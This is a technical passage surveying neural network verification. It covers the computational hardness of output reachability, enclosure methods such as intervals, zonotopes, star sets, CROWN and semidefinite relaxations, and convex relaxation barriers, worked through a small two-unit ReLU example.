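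If every edge has weight 1, the greatest output on the unit box is the largest number of edges that can cross a cut. For a triangle, that number is 2. Finding it for general graphs is also NP-hard. The least output is easy to find because it is always 0, which the network outputs whenever all the inputs are equal. One end of a network's range can therefore be easy to find even when the other is hard.

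Considering only networks with one output also loses no generality. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that any combination of linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs can be reduced to a question about a single output. For example, a and b are both nonnegative exactly when the smaller of them, a − ReLU(a − b), is nonnegative.

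### Few inputs, many layers

When a network has few inputs, it is possible to go through all its linear regions and solve one LP in each. Suppose that it has d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n units in each hidden layer. The first hidden layer divides the input space into at most about n^d regions. Each later hidden layer can divide every existing region into about n^d more, so the total is about

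n^((ℓ−1)d).

For the small network, n, ℓ and d are all 2, so the bound is 4, which is also the actual number of regions. For an ACAS Xu network, n is 50, ℓ is 7 and d is 5, so the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51.

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows quickly. A better method might keep d out of the exponent of n, as methods for some related problems do. For example, Froese, Grillo and Skutella give an algorithm that decides whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different input vectors to the same output. It takes about (d+1)^d steps times a polynomial whose degree doesn't depend on d.

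*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) showed that reachability almost certainly has no such method. The result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and states that 3SAT with n variables cannot be solved in 2^(o(n)) time, where o(n) means anything that grows more slowly than n. Under this assumption, for any fixed number of layers (at least two), the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d.

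The proof starts from a graph in which each node has one of k colors. The problem is to find one node of each color so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. Trying every combination takes a number of steps that grows like the number of nodes to the power k, and under the hypothesis, no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k. The network needs only k inputs, one for each color, however large the graph is.

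Each node gets a whole number, and three ReLUs produce a narrow spike of height 1 when the input for its color equals that number. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. Suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 4 and 8. The possible sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10, so each sum identifies one pair. If the only edge joins red 2 and blue 4, the network has another spike where the two inputs add to 6. The output is then 3 at (2, 4), one for each node and one for the edge, but 2 at (1, 4), where there is no edge. With k colors, the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 exactly when the graph contains the required nodes.

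The theorem concerns the whole input space, but it also holds for networks without biases, so the scaling argument extends it to any box around the origin.

Depth is a separate source of difficulty. With one input and one hidden layer of n units, the output is a line with at most n bends, which are easy to check. But Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for a single input if the number of layers can grow. In their proof, the first layers split the input into digits, and each digit is the number of a variable to set to true. With ten variables numbered 0 to 9, the input 274 sets variables 2, 7 and 4 to true. The remaining layers evaluate a logical formula with these values. The theorem allows any real input, but if any input gives a positive output, so does one of these whole numbers, which all lie in a bounded interval.

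They also show that the exponent (ℓ−1)d can't in general be replaced by something like ℓ + d, because the exponent must grow like the square of that sum when the numbers of layers and inputs grow together. The theorem again concerns all real inputs, and the same argument about whole-number inputs extends it to bounded boxes. A method whose exponent was a fixed fraction of (ℓ−1)d would not contradict these results, so "essentially optimal" still leaves room for improvement. Their paper leaves open whether such a method exists.

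### Approximate answers

Many uses of reachability need only a rough maximum, but finding one can be as hard as finding the exact value. Froese and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can approximate the greatest output within any fixed factor, unless P = NP. Their proof turns an NP-hard problem into a network whose greatest output is positive if the problem has a solution, and zero or negative if it doesn't. An approximation within any fixed factor would therefore show whether a solution exists. The theorem covers bounded regions, since the inputs in the proof lie between 0 and a number M that depends on the problem.

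This kind of hardness depends on where zero is, because adding 100 to the output changes every ratio but leaves the network just as hard to analyze. An error measured in the output's own units is more informative. For example, the greatest output of Soltanalian's network is always a multiple of 1/3, so finding it with an error below 1/6 is NP-hard.

Estimating the greatest output remains NP-hard in general even if a much larger error is allowed. A theorem by the computer scientist Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. The greatest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.9 of that for the second, so an estimate with an error below 5% of m/3 would distinguish them.

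### Random noise in the weights

The simplex method for linear programming can take exponential time on specially built examples, but its expected running time is polynomial after a little random noise is added to the numbers. Smoothed analysis studies this effect by letting an adversary choose the problem, changing it slightly with random noise, and averaging the running time over the noise. Noise might also make hard networks easy if their hardness depended on weights that match exactly.

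Soltanalian showed that adding small random noise to a network's weights and biases doesn't make the reachability problem easy in general. The original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and each receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. The noisy values are limited to between −2 and 2 and rounded to finitely many binary digits. The input region, a unit box, and the output threshold stay fixed. No verifier that always answers correctly has polynomial expected running time for every original network, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve all problems in NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

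The proof uses the 10% gap from Håstad's theorem. A threshold of 19m/60 lies halfway between the two possible cases for the greatest output, with a margin of m/60 (about 0.017m) on each side. The network has at most 14m + 4 weights and biases. Adding up the largest change each could make to the output shows that, on average, the noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m anywhere in the box. Both the margin and the shift grow in proportion to m, so a larger network doesn't need smaller noise. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% because the formulas in the proof have at least 64 clauses. A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore solve the original NP-hard problem with very few errors.

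The proof would fail without such a large gap. Soltanalian combined up to 128 copies of a network with 32 ReLUs and measured the noise level at which the guarantee still held in half of the trials. When every copy had an unsatisfied clause, that level was about 0.0011 for both one copy and 128. When only one of the 128 copies had an unsatisfied clause, it fell to 0.0000085.

### Sigmoid and tanh networks

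The argument from activation patterns does not work for the sigmoid function, e^z/(e^z + 1), or for tanh, because their graphs are curved everywhere. For networks that use these functions, it is not even clear that the exact problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, however long it takes.

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about real numbers is true if the statement is built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical words such as "for every". Tarski's exponential function problem is whether such an algorithm still exists when the statements can also include the exponential function. The problem dates from the 1950s, and in 2023 Isac and colleagues described it as still open.

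Tarski's question has been proved equivalent to deciding exact verification questions for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(z) + 1). An algorithm for either problem would give an algorithm for the other. Because the equivalence is for networks that may combine all four functions, a negative answer to Tarski's question would not show that verification is undecidable for networks with only sigmoid units.

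Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) show in *Verisig* that sigmoid reachability is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. The conjecture would also give a positive answer to Tarski's question. Without assuming the conjecture, they show that the problem is decidable for networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs if the weights are rational and so are e^b for every hidden bias b and e^(c/q) for every endpoint c of the box, where q is a whole number calculated from the weights.

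These assumptions exclude almost every ordinary network, although Ivanov and colleagues call them mild. The number e^r is irrational for every nonzero rational r, so a single nonzero rational bias violates the condition, as does an input range from −1 to 1.

Allowing a small error removes the problem of decidability. Suppose we want to know whether a network's greatest output is at least 0, and that output is exactly 0. An algorithm that computes ever narrower bounds might place it within 0.001 of 0, then within 0.000001, and never be able to stop. If either answer is acceptable when the greatest output is within some tolerance of 0, the algorithm can stop once its bounds are narrow enough. Ivanov and colleagues show that sigmoid reachability is decidable in this weaker sense.

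Isac and colleagues define the tolerant version of the problem as deciding whether the greatest output is at least −ε. Taken literally, this only moves the threshold, and adding ε to the output bias turns it back into the exact problem. The tolerance helps only if both answers are acceptable for values near the threshold. Even then, decidability does not guarantee a fast algorithm. For ReLU networks, the problem is decidable without a tolerance, but Soltanalian's construction shows that it remains NP-hard with one.

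### Trained networks

All these theorems concern the hardest networks of each size, which the proofs build from formulas or graphs, not by training on data. The theorems do not predict how long a verifier will take on a trained network. The 121 undecided units in Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST network allow up to 2^121 patterns, or about 10^36, yet their MILP method needed only a few seconds per image. Yang and colleagues computed exact output sets for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, even though the bound for one such network is 10^51 regions.

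Soltanalian lists several properties that could still allow polynomial-time verification, including a fixed number of inputs, a limited number of undecided units, and wide margins produced by training. It is unclear which of these properties trained networks have. Small weights and few connections are not enough, because the one-hidden-layer networks in Froese and colleagues' proofs have both. Froese and colleagues expect an easy case to need few linear regions that are also easy to list, but they don't know of a natural assumption that guarantees this, or whether networks trained on real data would satisfy such an assumption.

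## How can the output set be enclosed without computing it exactly?

An enclosure is usually much easier to compute than the reachable output set. The common methods push a simple shape through the network layer by layer or put simple bounds on each unit. They allow some extra values wherever a ReLU could be either active or inactive, which avoids the exponential search over activation patterns. The number of extra values depends mostly on how much information a method keeps about how units vary together.

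### What an enclosure can prove

An enclosure can prove a property but usually can't refute it. For example, a proof that y1 ≤ 4 on the square shows that y1 never reaches 4.5, but not whether it reaches 3.5, because the enclosure may include values the network never outputs. The only exception is an enclosure that consists entirely of unwanted outputs, since every input then violates the property.

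When the tool NNV uses an enclosure, the result can only be "safe" or "uncertain". Tran and colleagues explain that if the result is uncertain, NNV runs the network on sampled inputs and reports a violation only if one of them produces an unsafe output.

The ImageStar paper by Tran and colleagues tests VGG19, a large image classifier, on a photograph of a bell pepper. They added 98% of a change designed to fool the network, plus a tiny range around that level. Exact analysis took 68 seconds and found images in this range that VGG19 misclassified, one of them as a strawberry. The enclosure took 64 seconds and returned "unknown". The difference in time is usually larger, but here the input region was very small.

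### Interval propagation

The simplest method keeps a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the limits by a center μ and a radius r. An affine step Ax + b changes these to

μ′ = Aμ + b and r′ = |A|r,

where |A| is the matrix A without its minus signs. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases, so it turns limits l and u into ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

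For the small network, the inputs have center 0 and radius 1, so z1 and z2 both have center 0 and radius 2. After ReLU, h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2], so y1 = h1 + h2 + 1 lies in [1, 5], which contains the true range, [1, 3].

The limits on h1 and h2 are exact, so the whole error comes from adding them. h1 equals 2 only at (1, 1), and h2 equals 2 only at (1, −1). Intervals don't record that both units depend on the same two inputs, so the calculation combines values that never occur together.

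Interval bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, according to Gowal and colleagues. The bounds are often very loose for a network with ordinary training, but training can tighten them. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep the interval bounds on the margins favorable. A MILP solver could not prove safety against pixel changes of up to 0.3 for 8.05% of MNIST test images; the figure for the best earlier method was 19.32%. Because the 8.05% comes from a MILP solver, it doesn't depend on interval bounds being tight.

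### Zonotopes

A zonotope, like any star, can be passed through affine steps exactly, so it preserves the dependence between units that intervals lose. Each unit's value is a center plus a weighted sum of shared coefficients ε1, ε2, …, each ranging from −1 to 1. The unit's bounds are therefore its center plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of those weights.

ReLU is exact too if the unit is always active or always inactive. For an undecided unit with limits l < 0 < u, the usual rule adds a new coefficient:

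h = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

This confines h to a band between two parallel lines of slope λ. The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper one meets the ReLU curve at both l and u.

In the small network, z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2, and both λ and μ are 1/2. The rule gives

h1 = 1/2 + (ε1 + ε2 + ε3)/2
h2 = 1/2 + (ε1 − ε2 + ε4)/2
y1 = 2 + ε1 + (ε3 + ε4)/2,

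so y1 lies in [0, 4]. The upper bound is better than with intervals because ε2 cancels: raising x2 raises z1 and lowers z2 by the same amount. The lower bound is worse because the band dips below zero. At z1 = −2 it allows h1 = −1, which no ReLU can output. The new coefficients ε3 and ε4 are also independent of the inputs and of each other, although the true errors they stand for are not.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through almost the same network, with inputs between 0 and 1 and the output h1 + h2. It obtains the enclosure [0, 3], while the true range is [0, 2]. The paper uses μ = 1/2 for the new coefficient, but with l = −1 and u = 1 the rule gives μ = 1/4. The enclosure is still valid, but the correct value would tighten it to [0, 2.5].

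Another option is a horizontal band from 0 to u, which makes h1 = 1 + ε3 and h2 = 1 + ε4 and puts y1 back in [1, 5]. Neither [0, 4] nor [1, 5] contains the other. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that there is one best way to enclose a ReLU with intervals, but richer shapes allow many ways that can't be ranked, and it is hard to predict which will do well in practice.

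### Approximate star sets

A star can have inequalities on its coefficients, so it can follow the ReLU curve more closely. Instead of splitting at an undecided unit, the approximate version adds one coefficient for h and three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together, these constraints describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU curve between l and u. Allowing the binary variable in the MILP encoding to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same constraints.

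Linear programming over this star gives [1, 4] for y1. The lower bound is now exact because h cannot be negative, but the upper bound is still too high by 1. At (1, 0), for example, z1 and z2 are both 1, and each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5 where the true output is 1. Each triangle constrains only one unit, based on that unit's input. The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 would remove the error, but it involves both units and does not follow from any combination of the triangles.

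The additional inequalities make a large difference on the ACAS Xu networks. Property 3 holds for 42 of the 45 networks. In Tran and colleagues' tests of NNV, approximate stars proved it for 29 of them in 52 seconds total. Zonotopes took 3 seconds but proved it for only 2. Exact stars took 1,371 seconds to determine whether it holds for each of the 45 networks.

### Linear bounds carried back from the output

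Another approach starts from the output and works backward. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. It puts each undecided ReLU between two lines,

a·z ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the lower slope a can be any number from 0 to 1.

To bound y1 from above, start with y1 = h1 + h2 + 1. Both units have positive weights, so replace each with its upper line:

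y1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 3.

The greatest value of x1 + 3 on the square is 4. The x2 terms cancel, as they do with zonotopes, because we substitute for both units before maximizing. If a unit had a negative weight, we would use its lower line instead. In a deeper network, we repeat the substitution at every layer until only the inputs remain. This gives a single linear function of the inputs, whose extremes on a box or ball have a simple formula.

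For the lower bound, let the slopes be a1 and a2. Then

y1 ≥ a1·z1 + a2·z2 + 1 = 1 + (a1 + a2)·x1 + (a1 − a2)·x2.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the square is 1 − 2·max(a1, a2). Slopes of 0 give the exact minimum, 1, and slopes of 1 give −1. Slopes of 1/2 give 0 and make the two lines parallel, forming the same band as the zonotope. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always used parallel lines.

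All of this requires the limits l and u for every undecided unit. CROWN finds them by treating each hidden unit as an output and working backward through the earlier layers. For a network with m layers of n units each, the work grows as m²n³.

### Choosing the lower slope

CROWN gives the lower line slope 1 if u ≥ −l and slope 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between that line and the ReLU curve. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 units, the pixel change they could prove harmless with this rule was on average 26% larger than with Fast-Lin, but the average time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds on one processor core.

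A small area does not guarantee a good bound on the output. In the small network, u = −l = 2, so the two slopes leave equal areas. The rule breaks the tie by choosing slope 1, which gives a bound of −1, the worst possible.

Slope 1 sometimes gives a tighter lower bound than slope 0. On the box where x1 runs from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1, z1 and z2 both range from −0.5 to 2. Slopes of 1 give y1 ≥ 1 + 2·x1 ≥ 2, which is the exact minimum, while slopes of 0 give only y1 ≥ 1.

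The best slope therefore depends on the region and the output. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to improve the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the adjustment can stop at any time. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this in *SDP-CROWN* as maximizing the lower bound over all the slopes. On the square, α-CROWN would move both slopes to 0.

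### Merging the last layer with the margin

Subtracting the interval bounds on the logits, [1, 5] and [−2, 2], gives a margin between −1 and 7, so label 2 seems possible. But a margin of −1 would require h1 to be 0 in y1 and 2 in y2 at once. Subtracting the two logits' weights before computing bounds, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do, reduces the margin to 1 + 2·h2, and intervals then give its exact range, [1, 5].

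Gowal and colleagues prove that merging the last layer with the margin never gives a looser interval bound than subtracting afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same step for CROWN. With a lower slope of 0, CROWN also gives [1, 5], but with a slope of 1 it gives [−3, 5].

Zonotopes merge the layers automatically, since both logits use the same coefficients εi. The margin is then 2 + ε1 − ε2 + ε4, which lies in [−1, 5]. The crude intervals give a better result here because the zonotope still allows h2 to be negative.

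Some recent work still compares separate ranges. Wang and colleagues, for instance, define robustness as requiring the lower bound of the correct logit to exceed the upper bound of every other logit. This test is sound but stricter than necessary, and the small network fails it even with exact ranges.

### Smooth activation functions

Intervals work unchanged for tanh and sigmoid, since both functions always increase. Linear bounds need new lines, which depend on the sign of z. Where z is positive, tanh bends downward, so any tangent lies above the curve and the chord between the two ends lies below it. Where z is negative, the tangents lie below the curve and the chord lies above it. If z can take both signs, CROWN draws the upper line from the left end of the curve to a point of tangency on the positive side, which a binary search can find. It draws the lower line from the right end to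 a point of tangency on the negative side. If a point of tangency would lie outside the range of z, CROWN uses the chord for that line instead.

If tanh replaces both ReLUs in the small network, y1 ranges from −0.52 to 2.52 on the square. Interval bounds give [−0.93, 2.93]. Linear bounds, with an upper line of about 0.58·z + 0.20 for each unit, give [−0.56, 2.56]. The linear bounds are close to exact here because tanh has no sharp corner inside the range.

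Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, bound the network as a whole instead of unit by unit. They start from the output and its gradient at the center x0 of the region, and bound how fast the gradient can change. For a box of radius ε with n inputs, the result is

f(x) ≤ f(x0) + ε·(sum of the gradient's absolute entries) + n·M·ε²/2,

where M is an upper limit on the curvature. For the tanh network this is 1 + 2ε + 1.54ε². At ε = 1 it gives 4.54, which is worse than intervals. At ε = 0.1 it gives 1.215, and the true maximum is 1.199. The method therefore suits small regions, and Sharifi and Fazlyab split larger ones. Linear bounds are even closer in this example, but they have to pass through every layer separately, and their slopes need not match the network's gradient at any point.

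### Softmax

If softmax is the last step, we can substitute bounds on the margins directly into the formula for the confidence. But some networks, especially transformers, also use softmax in the middle, where we need bounds that still depend on the scores so that later steps can use them. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds, which convex optimization can handle, and shows that they are tighter than the linear bounds in earlier work on transformers.

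One construction bounds softmax by treating it as a sum of exponentials followed by a reciprocal. With two labels whose scores differ by a margin d, the confidence in the higher-scoring label is 1/S, where S = 1 + e^(−d). The exponential curve lies below its chord, so replacing it with the chord increases S and gives a lower bound on 1/S. The reciprocal curve also lies below its chord, so that chord gives an upper bound on 1/S. If d ranges from 1 to 5, both bounds are exact at the endpoints. At d = 3, the true confidence is 0.953 and the bounds are 0.842 and 0.962.

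### Quadratic constraints and semidefinite programs

Three inequalities with one product describe a ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(z − h) ≥ 0.

The first two imply that the product cannot be positive, so it must be zero, and h is either 0 or z. The products make the problem hard. A semidefinite program (SDP) relaxes it by treating every product of two variables as a new variable and arranging these in a matrix P. For real values of the variables, P equals v·vᵀ, where v lists the number 1 and all the variables. P then has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. As *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains, the relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the rest, which makes the problem convex.

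For the small network we can find the SDP's bound by hand. The constraints give h1² = h1·z1 and h2² = h2·z2. Adding these and completing the squares gives

(h1 + h2 − x1)² + (h1 − h2 − x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right-hand side is at most 2 on the square, so h1 + h2 is at most x1 + √2, and y1 is at most 2 + √2, or about 3.41. The SDP has the same optimum, which is tighter than the linear methods' bound of 4 because the equation connects the two units.

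We can tighten the SDP by requiring products of entries of h and h − z to be nonnegative, since those entries are never negative themselves. The SDP solution that gives the bound of 3.41 violates this requirement because its entry for (h1 − z1)(h2 − z2) is about −0.21. Requiring that entry to be nonnegative lowers the bound on y1 to at most 3.31.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, impose this condition on every entry of the matrix, which makes the relaxation "doubly non-negative". Each iteration of a standard solver takes time that grows with the cube of the matrix size, so they write the matrix as a product of two thin ones, which leaves far fewer numbers to find. In tests on 100 ReLU networks, the bounds matched the exact MILP answer in 95% of cases. However, the smaller problem isn't convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum, which need not be a valid bound. The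 method separately checks whether the solution is globally optimal, and only a solution that passes gives a guarantee.

Finitely many quadratic inequalities can't describe tanh exactly. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* fits quadratic inequalities to samples of the curve and proves that they also hold between the samples. The proof replaces tanh with polynomials plus an error allowance and shows that the expressions that must be nonnegative are sums of squares. The final description has nine inequalities. With only the two standard ones, the output ranges of random tanh networks were 39% to 95% wider, but the computation took 40% to 95% less time.

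### Round input regions

The methods based on single units give loose bounds when the input region is a Euclidean ball, because they first enclose the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface.

If the input set of the small network is the disk x1² + x2² ≤ 1, the maximum of y1 is still 3. Both z1 and z2 range from −√2 to √2, so the upper lines give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2 and y1 ≤ 3.41. In the equation with the two squares, the right-hand side is now at most 1, which gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and the exact bound y1 ≤ 3.

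The two bounds on h1 + h2 have the same slope and differ only in the constant. Chiu and colleagues use this fact in SDP-CROWN, which keeps the slopes from ordinary linear bounds and calculates a better constant from the SDP, with one extra parameter per layer. The calculation stays about as simple as linear bound propagation.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 units, which is too large for ordinary SDP methods, SDP-CROWN proved that the label was correct and could not change for 63.5% of the images, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN proved this for 2.5%, and two versions that also split the problem into cases did so for 5% and 6%. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, one of the crudest methods, proved it for 47.5% in almost no time. So α-CROWN, which works well on boxes, can do much worse than a simple method on balls.

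### Cost, tightness and hardware

The table lists the results for the small network on the square, with the last layer merged for the margin.

| Method | y1 | Margin | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [1, 3] | [1, 5] | up to one LP per activation pattern |
| Intervals | [1, 5] | [1, 5] | two matrix-vector products per layer |
| Zonotopes | [0, 4] | [−1, 5] | one matrix product per layer, with a column for each coefficient |
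| Approximate stars | [1, 4] | [1, 5] | up to two LPs for each unit that may be undecided |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | [1, 4] | [1, 5] | matrix products from each layer back to the input |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | [−1, 4] | [−3, 5] | the same |
| SDP | [1, 3.41] | [1, 5] | one large matrix problem for the whole network |

Graphics processors multiply matrices very quickly, so they suit intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds. They help much less with stars, where solving many separate linear programs takes most of the time. In the VGG19 analysis by Tran and colleagues, the ReLU and max-pooling layers took nearly all the time because of these linear programs.

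*Quadratic Characterizations* compares the methods on the ACAS Xu networks, using the input region of property 1. The next table gives the average width of the range computed for the first output. Computing ranges for all five outputs requires ten bounds, two for each output.

| Method | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes (CORA) | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |
| Linear bounds (α-CROWN) | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
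| Approximate stars (NNV) | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| SDP, each ReLU separate | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| SDP, ReLUs linked in groups of up to ten | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| The same, with tighter limits on hidden units | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the time to find the limits |

The tightest SDP ranges are about a quarter as wide as those from α-CROWN, but computing ten bounds at 258 seconds each takes 43 minutes per network. Yang and colleagues used face lattices to compute the exact output sets for the same property in about 12 minutes per network, on a different computer. The slowest enclosure is hard to justify for these networks, which have only five inputs. The SDP may be better used to supply limits on the hidden units to a faster tool. Supplying these limits to α-CROWN made its ranges about 33% narrower.

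The methods rank differently on tanh networks. The same paper reports averages over 2,700 random tanh networks with 10 to 40 inputs, two to six hidden layers and 16 to 64 units per layer. Zonotopes gave ranges 10% to 36% wider than the SDP did, and approximate stars gave ranges 36% to 104% wider. α-CROWN was up to 24.5% better than the SDP on narrow networks and up to 26.6% worse on the widest ones. On the largest networks, the SDP took 378 seconds, approximate stars and α-CROWN about 22 seconds each, and zonotopes 0.12 seconds. α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and the others on a desktop computer, so small differences in time mean little. Random weights may also favor different methods than trained weights do.

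On a trained tanh controller with 27 inputs, the methods were much closer. The SDP's bounds were on average 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's and 6.4% tighter than those from approximate stars. Computing bounds in 360 directions took 28.5 seconds with the SDP and 3.6 seconds with α-CROWN. Bounds in many directions together enclose the output set, since each one rules out everything beyond a flat boundary. The small network's output set is a triangle, so three exact bounds are enough to describe it: y1 ≤ 3, y1 − y2 ≥ 1 and y1 + y2 ≥ 1. Replacing the bound of 3 with the linear methods' bound of 4 increases the triangle's area from 4 to 9.

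## How tight can an enclosure be, and how does splitting close the gap?

Relaxing each ReLU separately limits how tight the bounds can be. For y1 in the small network, the tightest upper bound these methods can give is 4, although the true maximum is 3. Constraints that link several units can remove this gap, but no fixed relaxation is exact for every network. Splitting the problem into cases can always make the bounds exact for a ReLU network, although the number of cases may grow exponentially.

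### The best relaxation of a single ReLU

Approximate stars use the triangle relaxation, which allows an undecided unit any pair (z, h) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), where l and u are the bounds on z. All three corners lie on the ReLU curve, so any convex set that contains the curve must contain the whole triangle. This means no convex relaxation that relates h only to z can be tighter.

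In the small network, the two triangles give y1 ≤ x1 + 3, and so y1 ≤ 4, because each triangle uses only one unit's limits. Together, these limits allow z1 and z2 to both equal 2, but no input in the square produces that pair.

### The 2019 barrier study

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of methods cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation. The family includes CROWN, Fast-Lin and the usual zonotope rule, all of which give up some tightness for speed. Solving the triangle relaxation exactly might still have given bounds good enough for practical use.

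To find out, they solved linear programs for the lower and upper limits of every hidden unit, and then for the margins. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a 1,000-node cluster. The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each figure bounds the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some permitted change. The MILP solver had an hour per problem and did not always finish, so its result is a range.

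| Training | Largest pixel change | Robust error, from MILP | Upper bound, triangle solved exactly | Upper bound, faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To be easy to verify | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The barrier matters much more for some networks than for others. Even the exact triangle solution overestimates the error by at least 27 percentage points for the network trained on adversarial examples, but by less than three for the network trained to be easy to verify.

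Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest pixel change they could prove harmless, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, this change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful change PGD found. PGD can miss smaller harmful changes, so the relaxation may not account for the whole gap.

Leading tools now use bounds like the triangle bound inside a search, rather than stopping at the bound itself.

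### Constraints that link units

In the small network, one joint constraint is enough. Since each ReLU is the larger of 0 and its input,

h1 + h2 = max(0, z1, z2, z1 + z2).

None of these four values exceeds 2 on the square, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1. Adding the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 to the triangles gives y1 ≤ 3, the exact maximum. A relaxation that uses such constraints on groups of units is called a multi-neuron relaxation.

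Another way past the barrier is to keep one unit at a time but relate it to all of its inputs instead of only their sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this with inequalities like those that Anderson and colleagues derived for MILP. For the small network they include

h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

The sum of these two is again h1 + h2 ≤ 2. In the paper's tests, a fast algorithm based on such inequalities beat the strongest possible method that uses only triangles.

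Computing joint constraints for every group of units would take too long, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes them only for a few units where the ordinary bounds seem weakest. With this change, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on MNIST networks, and its running time fell by 17%.

### A barrier for all convex relaxations

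*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that joint constraints cannot always close the gap, even with the tightest possible relaxation of each layer, which links all its units at once. For any input polytope and any number T, there is a ReLU network whose true maximum this relaxation overestimates by at least T.

A small extension of the running example shows why. Restrict the inputs to the segment where x1 = 0 and x2 runs from −1 to 1. At most one of h1 and h2 is then positive, so the pairs (h1, h2) form an L with its corner at (0, 0) and its ends at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now add a layer that computes the smaller of the two,

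h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2).

The true output is always 0. But a convex set that contains the L also contains (0.5, 0.5), where the output would be 0.5. Constraints on the later layer cannot remove this point. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error as large as we like.

A relaxation that covers both layers together would be exact here. But if enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged are inserted between the two, the relaxation no longer covers both. Mao and colleagues use this to show that a relaxation linking only a fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%, is inexact for some networks. They call this result a universal convex barrier. It also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks, and they checked their proofs in Lean.

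They give two ways to make the layer-by-layer relaxation exact. One is to add ReLU units that leave the function unchanged on the input region. For example, we can replace y1 by

3 − ReLU(3 − y1).

The added unit doesn't change the output on the square, where y1 never exceeds 3, but it makes the bound 3 because a ReLU is never negative. This doesn't help us find the maximum, since we must know it before we can add the unit. Mao and colleagues say that such rewriting cannot make single-neuron relaxations exact, but the added unit also gives the exact bound with the triangle relaxation. Their claim seems to need a stricter requirement, such as exact bounds on every smaller box too.

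The other way is to partition the input region into polytopes that remain convex after every layer. In the small network, the whole square already has this property. It becomes a diamond, then a triangle of pairs (h1, h2), then the output triangle. So one piece is enough, whereas a method that must fix the sign of every unit needs four. Mao and colleagues prove that the joint relaxation never needs more pieces than such a method, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Each piece may take much longer to bound, though, so using fewer pieces may not save time.

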